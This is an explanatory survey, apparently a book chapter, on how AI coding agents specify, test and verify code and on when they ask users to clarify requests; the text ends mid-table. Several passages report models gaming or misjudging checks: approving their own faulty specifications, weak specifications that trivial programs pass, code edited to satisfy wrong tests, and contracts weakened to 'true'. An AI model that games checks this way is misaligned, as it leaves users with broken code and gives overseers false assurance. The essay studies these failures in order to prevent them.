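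The score partly hides a weakness in the method. The expected outputs in its examples came from a program that a language model had written. If that program and the specification are both based on misreading "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, every example will agree with the misreading. VERINA has hidden tests that can expose such mistakes, but a user with a new request has no such tests.

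Expert-written specifications are not a reliable standard either. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 Lean problems that accepts a generated specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a human-written one. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports errors in 80 of the human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Claude Opus 4.6 also attempted the problems over several runs. For 159 of them, it produced a specification that it judged to be a reasonable reading of the description, and Sosso and colleagues inspected its work. CLEVER accepted only 67. In 13 problems, the description allowed a valid reading different from the human-written one, as "remove duplicates" did.

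Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, avoided human-written specifications by running the generated ones on test cases. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a site for programming contests where competitors devise inputs to break one another's programs. These inputs make good tests because people designed them to expose subtle mistakes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of tasks, and the other leading models managed between 51.1% and 57.8%. (Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri.)

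Models sometimes wrote faulty specifications for problems they could solve. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, and it solved 153 of them in Python. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Newer models may do better, but these results, from May 2026, are a good reason to run a specification on examples instead of asking a model whether it looks right.

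### Test suites that miss faults

Most software has tests but no proofs, so it matters how well coding agents turn a specification into tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications, typically over 5,000 words long, and asked them to write a complete test suite for each without seeing the application.

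The two main scores resemble Lahiri's measures. One is the share of tests that pass on the original application, which should be close to 100%. The other is the share of mutants the suite catches. Here a mutant is a copy of the application with a deliberate fault that breaks one requirement, and each application has 74 on average. In a separate task, the agents built the applications from the same specifications.

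| Agent | Tests that pass on the original | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The stronger agents understood the specifications well enough to build most of each application and to write tests that were nearly all correct, but their tests missed about half the mutants or more. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the application raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear wording in the specifications does not explain the missed mutants.

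The suites often lacked the right combination of inputs. One application, a code-search tool, has to accept several file paths at once. Its mutant ignored the second path, but Sol's tests supplied only one. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 had written a test for that feature, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed. Combining the suites of three agents raised the share of mutants caught from 54% for Opus alone to 59%.

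These suites miss half of the mutants, but ordinary bugs may be easier to catch because they can disturb several features. Egashira and colleagues designed each mutant to break one narrow requirement, and 73% of the mutants are each caught by only one test in the original suite. However, the benchmark's specifications were much more detailed than most developers' documentation. When Sol worked from the official documentation of 30 of the applications, it caught 4.0% of the mutants, compared with 25.5% from the benchmark's specifications. A long list of passing tests from an agent is therefore fairly weak evidence that it has checked every requirement.

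### From protocol documents to parsers

AI systems can get further where the task suits a domain-specific language. Fakhoury and colleagues built 3DGen to turn the published standards for internet protocols into descriptions in the language 3D, from which EverParse generates verified parsers. Handwritten parsers can contain serious mistakes for years. In 2019, developers fixed a fault that let Linux's parser for TCP, a basic internet protocol, read outside its permitted memory. The parser had been in the system for nearly 20 years.

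3DGen used three GPT-4 agents. One interpreted the standard, another wrote the 3D description, and the third ran the tools and reported errors. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a logical condition, generated packets that a draft would accept and packets it would reject. Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, then labelled each packet valid or invalid, and the agents revised the draft where its results differed from Wireshark's labels. Fakhoury and colleagues allowed five attempts per protocol and up to 15 revisions per attempt.

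For 9 of the 20 protocols, at least one attempt passed all the tests. For the other 11, Wireshark accepted packets that the descriptions rejected. Two of the researchers read the standards, decided that Wireshark was too lenient and changed the labels. 3DGen then had a passing description for all 20. Not all the changes were clear-cut. The standard for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 of the protocol but does not firmly require that the version field be 2. The researchers sided with the generated description.

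The solver can also compare two descriptions and either find a packet they treat differently or prove that none exists. This is a systematic version of the comparison Monperrus suggested making between two implementations. For one protocol, the solver found that a candidate wrongly allowed extra data at the end of a packet. The candidate had passed every test because none contained such data. The comparisons also exposed errors in three of seven descriptions written by EverParse's developers, and two cases in which 3DGen had matched Wireshark but omitted a required constraint.

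Several things about this domain helped. Published standards already described the intent, though imperfectly. The 3D language is small enough for a model to learn from a 2,000-line manual and for a solver to analyse, and its compiler was already verified. An independent program was also available to label the packets. By contrast, the charity's rules for thanking donors are not in any standard, and no existing program can label its letters as right or wrong.

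### Verified programs that are still wrong

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 pieces of code that Dafny had verified and found that 3,323 had weak specifications, meaning that the specification allows more than one output for the same input. To prove that a specification was weak, it produced a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs behave differently.

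One function calculates how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program correctly returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also passes verification, because the specification requires only that the answer not be negative.

The overall figure exaggerates the problem because most of the code came from a benchmark that has one strong and one weak specification for each problem, both written by a language model. But 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in that benchmark also turned out to be weak, counting only files with a single function. Some weakness is harmless, as when `shared` may return its numbers in any order. A specification that allows exactly one output can still be wrong if it states the wrong reading of "remove duplicates".

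Researchers had found the same weakness in larger systems. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system that carried out each request exactly once, although its specification did not require this. Other researchers removed the code that ensured this with a small patch, and the damaged version still passed verification.

Specifications can also be too strict or contradict themselves. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software with AI agents, reports 38 faulty specifications in 9 of its 43 repositories. The reference program did not satisfy some of them, and no program could satisfy others. These faults make verification fail, and someone has to find out why, so they are easier to notice than a specification that is too weak, which lets verification succeed. In *KVerus* (2026), failed proofs for a memory-management system exposed two missing conditions,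 which a human expert added.

Two of Philipp's agent-written programs show how an omission gets through. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

required: hash(K, H, X, session ID)

written: hash(K, X, H, session ID)

Every proof succeeded, and the two sides appeared to connect because that stage did not depend on the swapped order. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs had covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and nobody had specified the order of the values. In FrodoKEM, the agent's code encoded two bits per coefficient at every security level, which is correct only for the smallest. The official test values for the larger levels revealed the mistake. The agent had not written either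 of the checks that exposed these errors. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both.

A proof also covers only the situations in its theorem. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, reported that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed its test suite and proved, for data within a size limit, that

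decompress(compress(data)) = data

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this equation, so the test suite was still necessary. The equation also covers only data that the library itself has compressed, which a hostile file may not be. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million trial runs that produced no memory errors in the application code. The runs did reveal a denial-of-service fault, which the post attributes to a missing specification, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof had assumed was correct.

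The proof checker can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, that made Lean accept a bogus short proof of a theorem whose genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such bugs are much rarer than the other ways in which verified code goes wrong. One of these is a wrong specification, which the newsletter illustrates with a "provably correct" function called `inc`, short for increment, that subtracts 1. The function should add, but its specification requires only that it take and return an integer.

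## Asking the person which meaning was intended

A test or a proof can enforce the wrong reading of a request just as strictly as the right one. Only the user can say which reading they meant, but many users do not realise the request is ambiguous, because they had just one meaning in mind when they wrote it. Whoever writes the code therefore has to notice the ambiguity and ask.

### Finding an input on which the programs disagree

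If a language model writes the same function several times, the programs often behave differently. When two of them return different results for the same input, either one has a bug or the request left a choice open. The system can show the person that input with one of the outputs and ask whether that output is right. Monperrus suggested the same comparison for finding gaps in a specification, but without the question to the person.

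Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system of this kind, TiCoder. Lahiri, who worked on it, gives the example "Find the shared elements from two lists". This is the charity's `shared` function again, except that the request does not mention repeats. TiCoder works as follows:

1. The person writes the request and the function's name and inputs.
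2. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of candidate tests. Some of the tests are wrong.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the person whether that test is right.
5. The person answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function does not have to handle that input.
6. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer, then picks another test. It stops when it runs out of useful tests or reaches a limit on questions.
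7. The person receives the remaining programs, ranked, along with the tests they approved.

Lahiri's example has two questions:

| Test | Answer |
|---|---|
| `common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) == [2,3]` | yes |
| `common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) == [2,2]` | no |

The "no" rules out programs that keep repeats. To decide which test to show, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and how many fail, and calculates

score = smaller group ÷ larger group

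Suppose TiCoder has ten programs. Five return each shared number once, four keep repeats, and one returns only numbers that occur exactly once on each list. All ten pass the [2,3] test, so it scores 0. Four pass the [2,2] test and six fail it, so it scores 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. TiCoder would therefore ask about the [2,2] test first. Approving the [2,3] test would not rule out any programs, but the user could keep it as a test that later versions of the program must pass.

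After the "no", six programs remain. Given [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], five of them return [2] and one returns an empty list, so the person has to answer another question. TiCoder has a second mode, in which a person who rejects an output types the correct one. Typing [2] would have removed all the wrong programs at once.

An even split does not guarantee a useful answer. In one benchmark problem, the top-ranked test checked whether the ratio of zeroes to non-zeroes in an empty list is 0. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference solution crashed too, so the correct answer was "undefined", and TiCoder could not discard any programs.

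### How many questions it takes

A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2^k ways, so it can tell apart at most 2^k programs. If there are N candidates that all behave differently, finding the right one takes, in the worst case, at least

k ≥ log₂ N

questions. Suppose the request for `shared` leaves three choices open: whether to keep repeats, whether to sort the result, and whether to return an empty list or an error when the lists have nothing in common. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. One question about each choice halves the set every time, from eight to four to two to one, and log₂ 8 = 3, so no method can guarantee to do better. If each question ruled out only a single reading, it could take seven.

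The input has to test only the choice being asked about. The lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] work well for asking about repeats because the only number they share is 2. Sorting can't change the result [2,2], so even a person who cares about order could reject it only because of the repeat.

The bound is for the worst case. If one reading is much more likely than the others, asking about that reading alone will usually settle the matter in one question, though a wrong guess raises the total. The bound also assumes yes-or-no answers. If all eight readings give different outputs on some input, a person who types the intended output for that input can identify the right reading with one answer.

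### When the intended program is not among the candidates

Discarding candidate programs works only if one of the candidates is correct. Suppose some of TiCoder's candidates return each shared number once and the rest keep repeats, but the user wants only numbers that occur exactly once in each list. The user correctly rejects the output [2,2], so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. It then offers a program that returns [2], although the user wanted an empty list.

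If the user had typed the expected output, an empty list, the system would have detected that it needed new candidates, because none of the existing ones returns an empty list for that input. With yes-or-no answers, it can detect this only if the answers happen to eliminate every candidate.

Fakhoury and colleagues measured how often this limit matters by having GPT-4 write 100 programs for each problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They used a reference solution to simulate the user's answers, so the answers were never wrong.

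| | MBPP problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program, no questions | 67.1% |
| After one yes-or-no question | 81.6% |
| After five yes-or-no questions | 83.7% |
| After five questions, with corrected outputs | 85.8% |
| At least one of the 100 programs is right | 87.4% |

For about one problem in eight, none of the 100 programs was correct, so asking more questions could not have led to a correct one. On the rest, a single question produced most of the improvement. It helped about as much as putting all of the benchmark's own tests in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's score to 80.9%.

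### Judging an output and judging a program

Real users make mistakes, and they find some questions easier to answer than others. In the 1980s the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how a learner can work out an unknown rule by questioning a teacher, and distinguished two kinds of question. A membership query asks about a single case, such as whether a program's output for one input is right. An equivalence query proposes a complete answer, such as a whole program, and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, an input on which the program fails.

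Angluin's teacher answers both membership and equivalence queries perfectly. A person can usually answer a membership query by working through one small case. To answer an equivalence query, they have to consider every input, including those they have never thought about, and they have little reason to keep searching once the program looks right. But membership queries cannot confirm that a program is right, because it may still fail on an input nobody asked about.

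In the TiCoder user study, fifteen people each completed three tasks, deciding in each which of five programs, if any, was correct. For one task they saw all five programs, which is close to an equivalence query. For another they first gave yes-or-no answers about two tests, and for the third they supplied the outputs of the two tests themselves. In these last two tasks, TiCoder then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

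| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Person supplies outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Without questions, some participants ran only the programs that looked right to them, and others wrote tests that missed the bug.

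The study was small, and its design favoured TiCoder in several ways. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists six people from industry and nine from academia. The tasks were three short functions, and participants could not edit the prompt or the code. The researchers placed a correct program among the five and chose tests that would remove one or two wrong ones. People who answered questions therefore had fewer programs to judge, which by itself makes a correct choice more likely.

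Supplying outputs was also harder than approving them. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A mistake like this removes the correct program from the list.

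The wrong programs in the study came from GPT-3.5, and current models would make fewer mistakes on functions this small. But checking every input in one's head is no easier with a better model, so the case for asking people about single outputs is less dated than the study's percentages.

### Whether coding agents ask

TiCoder is designed to ask, but a coding agent has to decide for itself whether a request is clear enough. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 GitHub issues (bug reports or change requests). They replaced the issues with vague summaries and had a language model with access to the full text play the user.

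When the prompt did not mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. When the prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues. When the prompt said questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked needless questions on 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under either instruction.

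Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still rarely ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 command-line tasks such as setting directory permissions. They then left out or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints, and ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input. In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with unclear instructions. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%, so the software around a model can affect how often it asks as much as the choice of model does.

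Nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result of the same agent when it had complete instructions:

| Missing from the request | Task finished | Finished within the rules | Estimate if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
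| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The bottom row, on constraints, is the most worrying. A constraint might be a ban on opening files that contain secrets. Marking an agent down for breaking a rule it never saw is harsh, but the same situation arises when a user forgets to mention a rule. An agent that hasn't been given a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish the job without noticing that a prohibition is missing. Users should therefore state prohibitions at the start rather than rely on the agent to ask.

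Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, but these were general requests, so the result may have little bearing on coding.

### How much the answers help

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software satisfies every acceptance test. For two models, Li and colleagues also measured the results without questions and with complete requirements:

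| Tasks passed | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to the incomplete request. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

The gains are probably this large partly because the original requests left out details that nobody could guess, such as the expected output format. The agents' instructions also told them to clarify such details, so the results do not show that they would have asked unprompted. The simulated client had all the requirements from the start, and another model corrected its replies. A real client would be less reliable and could not have described requirements they had not yet discovered. But a real client could have looked at an early version of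 the software, which the benchmark did not allow.

An agent can also misunderstand the answer it receives. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate run. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that were hidden at first but that the client had then fully explained. When an agent's answer was wrong, its code passed the tests for that requirement 34% to 68% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when the answer was right. Asking an agent to explain a requirement back before it starts coding could therefore catch some misunderstandings with little effort.

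More questions do not always help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to write the questions for a separate coding agent. It learned to favour information that tends to help agents succeed, such as error messages, and to ask only for things a user could plausibly know. "Which Python version?" is a good question by that standard, while "What is the middleware execution order?" asks about the program's internals. On 250 vague GitHub issues, with a simulated user, the agent's results were:

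| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

GPT-5 and the trained model differed by only three solved issues, so the useful finding is that three questions did about as well as five. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions solved 24.4% of issues, hardly more than with no questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text.

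An agent can avoid some questions by reading the code first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the codebase and then asked roughly four questions per issue. When the prompt required questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six straight away, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

### Questioning the developer at length

The operating-system project OSFoundry has a separate stage for questioning the developer. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification agent that reads the developer's request and the relevant code, looks for missing or conflicting information, and "grills" the developer about it. After each answer, the agent returns to the code and may find more to ask. When the agent and the developer agree on what the change should do, the agent writes a plan and a specification. The plan includes non-goals, which are things the change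 must leave alone.

Zhang and colleagues used this process to specify a small operating system based on xv6, which the agents then rebuilt. The rebuilt system started up and passed all 70 functional tests. However, the study had no version without the questions for comparison, and xv6's original code already settled most of the intended behaviour.

OSFoundry also fixed 9 of 11 recent bugs in the Linux kernel, while the coding agent Codex fixed 5 with the same underlying model. The researchers switched off the questioning stage for this test, so the result doesn't measure the value of questions. The two failures show where questions might have helped. In one, a file-system check had to require that a name start immediately after a fixed header. OSFoundry's version required only that the name start somewhere inside the record, so the system could read a name from the wrong place.

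A developer who knew the file format could have answered a question about the position in seconds, but the agent would first have had to suspect that it mattered. Comparing candidate programs would have revealed this only if at least one had applied the stricter rule, and both OSFoundry and Codex failed this task.

### Repairing the request without a person

*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) tries to avoid asking the person questions. It gathers information from the existing code and uses it to expand the request into structured requirements. It then generates a program and tests from these requirements. If the program passes all the tests, WiseSpec accepts the requirements. Otherwise it classifies the fault as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, revises the requirements and tries again.

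On problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software, WiseSpec solved 56% with Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Code solved 53%. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap was wider, at 35% to 24%. Stronger models may already infer much of this missing information.

The method suits existing software, where the surrounding code contains evidence of what people want. It cannot settle a choice when the code contains no evidence about it. As with VeriSpecGen's examples, a program and tests based on the same misreading would agree with each other, and WiseSpec would accept the requirements.

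### When a question is worth the interruption

A question takes up the person's time, and it may hold up the agent for hours if the person is away. Deciding whether to ask is much like deciding whether to write a criterion in advance, except that the person may not know the answer. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, a the probability that the person can give the right answer, w the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

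a × p × w > q

Suppose the agent building `shared` has a 20% chance of guessing wrong about repeats, the charity's staff can answer correctly nine times out of ten, and a correction would take ten minutes. The expected saving is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 minutes, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking. If the chance of a wrong guess were 5%, the saving would be 0.45 minutes, and the agent should make its best guess and tell the staff what it assumed. But if nobody would notice the mistake until the letters had gone out, and fixing it would then take five hours, even a 5% chance would justify a question. This calculation leaves out the harm from a wrong answer, which can be worse than no answer, as in the missing-number task.

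Even when agents can rebuild a function in minutes, w stays high for decisions that much later work depends on. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that when an agent builds a project from scratch, a missing requirement can affect the architecture and the interfaces that other programs use. In an existing project, it usually affects only local behaviour.

Good timing reduces q. In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent can therefore ask many of its questions together before it starts. The remaining requirements came up later, so the agent also needs a way to reach the person while it works.

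People may mind the questions less than developers of these tools fear. Participants in the user studies of *Curiosity by Design* (2025) strongly preferred an assistant that asked about vague requests, and TiCoder's questions did not significantly increase the time its tasks took. Participants in both cases were already at the screen. Someone who gives an agent a day's work and goes home has a stronger reason to want the questions before the work starts.

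## Correcting code and specification against each other

After the person answers the agent's questions, the agent writes a program and runs the checks, some of which usually fail. The simplest response is to treat the specification as correct and keep changing the program until it passes. This procedure is certain to finish under some conditions, but a coding agent's loop does not normally meet them.

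### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided synthesis is older than the language models that now write code. A synthesiser proposes a program, and a verifier searches for a counterexample that shows the program breaking the specification. If the verifier finds one, the synthesiser adds it to a list and proposes a program that handles everything on the list correctly. If the verifier establishes that none exists, the program meets its specification and the loop ends.

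Take the charity's function `shared`, which returns the numbers that are on both of two lists, without repeats. Suppose the synthesiser can choose from five programs:

- A always returns an empty list.
- B returns the first list.
- C returns every number on the first list that is also on the second, and keeps repeats.
- D returns the numbers that occur exactly once on each list.
- E returns each shared number once.

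The loop could then run like this:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Correct output | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1] and [1] | [1] | B, C, D, E |
| B | [1] and [2] | [] | C, D, E |
| C | [1,1] and [1] | [1] | E |
| E | none | – | E |

*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains why this loop must end. Each round excludes at least one candidate, and because the synthesiser keeps all the counterexamples, an excluded candidate can never return. With five candidate programs, the synthesiser can make at most five proposals.

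How quickly the loop ends depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. The lists [1,1] and [1] expose the faults in A, B, C and D, so a verifier that returned them first would have left only E. But in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) prove a limit on how much good counterexamples can help. In the worst case, the loop needs at least as many counterexamples as a perfectly helpful teacher would need examples to single out the right program.

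If there are infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end. Suppose candidate k works when the first list has at most k numbers and returns an empty list otherwise. The verifier rejects candidate 1 with a list of two numbers, candidate 2 with a list of three, and so on forever, even if a correct program is also among the candidates. Choosing counterexamples more carefully does not necessarily help. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) shows that always supplying the smallest counterexample does not let the loop succeed on any more sets of programs than supplying arbitrary counterexamples.

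Jha and Seshia also assume that the verifier always answers correctly. A test suite that misses faults does not meet that condition, and neither does a language model that reviews code.

### Keeping the old counterexamples

A coding agent's loop looks similar. A test fails, the agent reads the error message, and it edits the code. But nothing forces the new program to handle the earlier counterexamples. Suppose a model sees only the latest failure. If it learns that [1] and [2] should give an empty list, it might write a program that returns an empty list for every input. If it then learns that [1] and [1] should give [1], it might write one that returns the first list. That program fails on [1] and [2] again, and the model could alternate between the two programs forever.

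Rerunning every earlier check after each change prevents this, as long as the system rejects any program that fails one. If the number of possible programs were finite and the model never resubmitted a rejected one, the original argument would hold again. In practice, a model can write so many different programs that the guarantee is little help in predicting how long the search will take. Rerunning the checks is still useful because the agent will notice if a change makes the program fail a check it used to pass.

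*LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a logical formula solver that a coding agent built with no human-written code. It recommends that the agent write a regression test for each bug it fixes, which amounts to storing the counterexample. It also recommends saving the work often, so the agent can search the history for the change that broke something.

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) instead includes all the earlier programs and their failures in the prompt. This should make the model less likely to repeat them, but a model can ignore part of its prompt, so the rerun is still necessary.

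The quality of the feedback also matters. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), language models had to work out regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Counterexamples from a verifier improved the results substantially, especially when the models received them in clusters. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar effect for security faults. When a report identified a specific place in the code, the repairs tended to stay small and repeated rounds often made progress. Vague reports led to changes that spread across files, and the agent spent later rounds undoing side effects.

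### Whether the code, the check or the specification is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that only the program can be wrong, not the specification. *SpecFirst* (2026), in which an agent writes a specification before building a program, gives an example where it is less clear which one is wrong. The specification requires an error for invalid input but does not give the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. The program returns 1, but the test checks for 2. The specification permits both, so somebody has to find out which number the program's users need.

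The same thing can happen with `shared`, where a failed test might call for any of these corrections:

| What is wrong | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The code | It returns [2,2], although the specification forbids repeats | The code |
| The check | It insists on [2,3] and rejects [3,2], although any order will do | The test |
| The specification | It does not mention repeats, and the code and the test assume different things | The specification, after asking the charity, and then the code or the test |

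Misjudging whether the code or the specification is wrong can do lasting harm. If an agent changes correct code to satisfy a faulty test, the test passes, and it will fail if anyone later restores the correct behavior.

Egashira and colleagues had to deal with this when they wrote the specifications for TestSuiteBench, whose results showed that agents' tests miss many faults. They started with draft specifications of existing applications and corrected them as follows:

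1. One coding agent builds the application from the draft, and another writes a test suite from it.
2. The researchers run the new program on the reference tests, and the new tests on the original application and its mutants.
3. They collect three sorts of failure: a reference test that rejects the new program, a new test that rejects the original application, and a mutant that the new tests fail to catch.
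4. For each failure, they decide whether an agent did its job badly or the specification was at fault, because it left something out or was misleading.
5. An agent corrects the misleading passages and adds missing details from the reference tests.
6. They repeat the process until fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests trace to the specification.

The 5% is a share of the failures, so it does not mean that 95% of the specification is right. If 200 generated tests failed, up to nine of those failures could be due to errors in the specification. In 34 cases, minor problems also had to be fixed by hand.

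The procedure works because the original application is right by definition, so whenever the specification disagrees with it, the specification has to change. Someone building a new program has no existing application to check against, and would have to ask the person who wants the program about many of the same failures.

When a specification is already detailed, the fault is more often in the code. Of 50 failures labelled by hand for *SpecFirst*, 26 came from programs that did not follow a correct specification, and only two came from specifications that described the behaviour wrongly. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), where one agent writes both the code and the tests, the agent blamed the wrong one in less than 10% of the failures. Far more often, the code passed the agent's tests but both were wrong, so the agent had no failing test to diagnose.

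### Comparing separate accounts of the same function

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) looks for errors by comparing three descriptions of one function: the code, a formal contract and a docstring, which is a short description in English. It checks each pair in both directions, which makes six checks. In one, the verifier Dafny proves that the code meets the contract. In each of the others, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. For instance, if GPT-4 writes new code from the contract alone and that code behaves differently from the original, the contract has probably left something out.

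Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four deliberately wrong versions of each. Clover rejected all 240 wrong versions. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each comparison had one attempt, and 52 when each had ten. It also rejected nine of 33 programs in a human-written collection, and six of those contained errors.

The individual comparisons were much weaker than the total suggests. When the researchers weakened only the contract, writing new code from it exposed the problem in 26 of 60 cases, perhaps because GPT-4 often guessed the intended function anyway. Writing a new contract from the docstring and having Dafny compare it with the weakened one caught all 60.

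Clover only accepts or rejects, but the pattern of disagreements can suggest where the error is. With the weakened contracts, the docstrings that GPT-4 wrote from the code matched the originals every time, which suggests that the error is in the contract. This inference fails if two of the three (code, docstring and contract) reflect the same misreading of the request. Clover also requires a docstring that determines exactly one output for each input. "Remove duplicates" would not qualify, so ambiguity in the original request must be resolved before the comparison starts.

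*Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, which goes further and repairs the disagreement. ProofRover compares code, a contract and tests. Facts on which they agree become "hard intent", which a repair must preserve. The rest is "soft intent", which a repair may change. A person can also mark a test as trusted, which makes it hard intent.

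In one example, a language model wrote a function that returns the position of the first odd number in a list, or −1 if there is none. The contract required the number at the returned position to be odd, which makes no sense when the position is −1. The code was consistent with the contract's requirement that every number before that position be even, so ProofRover kept that requirement. It then weakened the contract to require an odd number at the returned position only when that position is valid.

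ProofRover could also have made verification succeed by replacing the contract with "true", a condition that every program meets, but trusted tests rule this out. One test requires a result of at least 0 for the list [2,3,4]. Dafny has to prove this from the contract alone, which it cannot do if the contract is "true". A second test requires −1 for [2,2,4], which leads ProofRover to add a clause about lists with no odd numbers. If that test instead required −3, the negative of the list's length, ProofRover would change both the contract and the code to match, so which parts it changes depends on what is trusted.

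Tests also made the contracts stronger. Mirchev and colleagues measured this with Lahiri's completeness measure, the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. Making only the code and the contract agree left the average almost unchanged, moving it from 0.48 to 0.51. In a separate set of programs, where the code and contract already agreed, bringing them into line with tests raised it from 0.27 to 0.88. ProofRover often failed to reach agreement. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 at its best setting, it succeeded on 31 of 60 programs whose code and contract disagreed, while asking the model to fix the errors worked on 12. Those models are long out of date, but the risk of repairing a contract until it rules nothing out does not depend on the model. The remedy is still to keep some examples that the repair may not change.

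### What changed during the proof of seL4

When people did this work by hand, they corrected specifications a great deal. The clearest example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls everything else). In 2009, its developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification. They did so in two steps, using an intermediate executable specification that they generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.

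| Proof step | Changes to the specifications | Changes to the C code |
|---|---|---|
| Executable specification against abstract specification | about 300 to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one | – |
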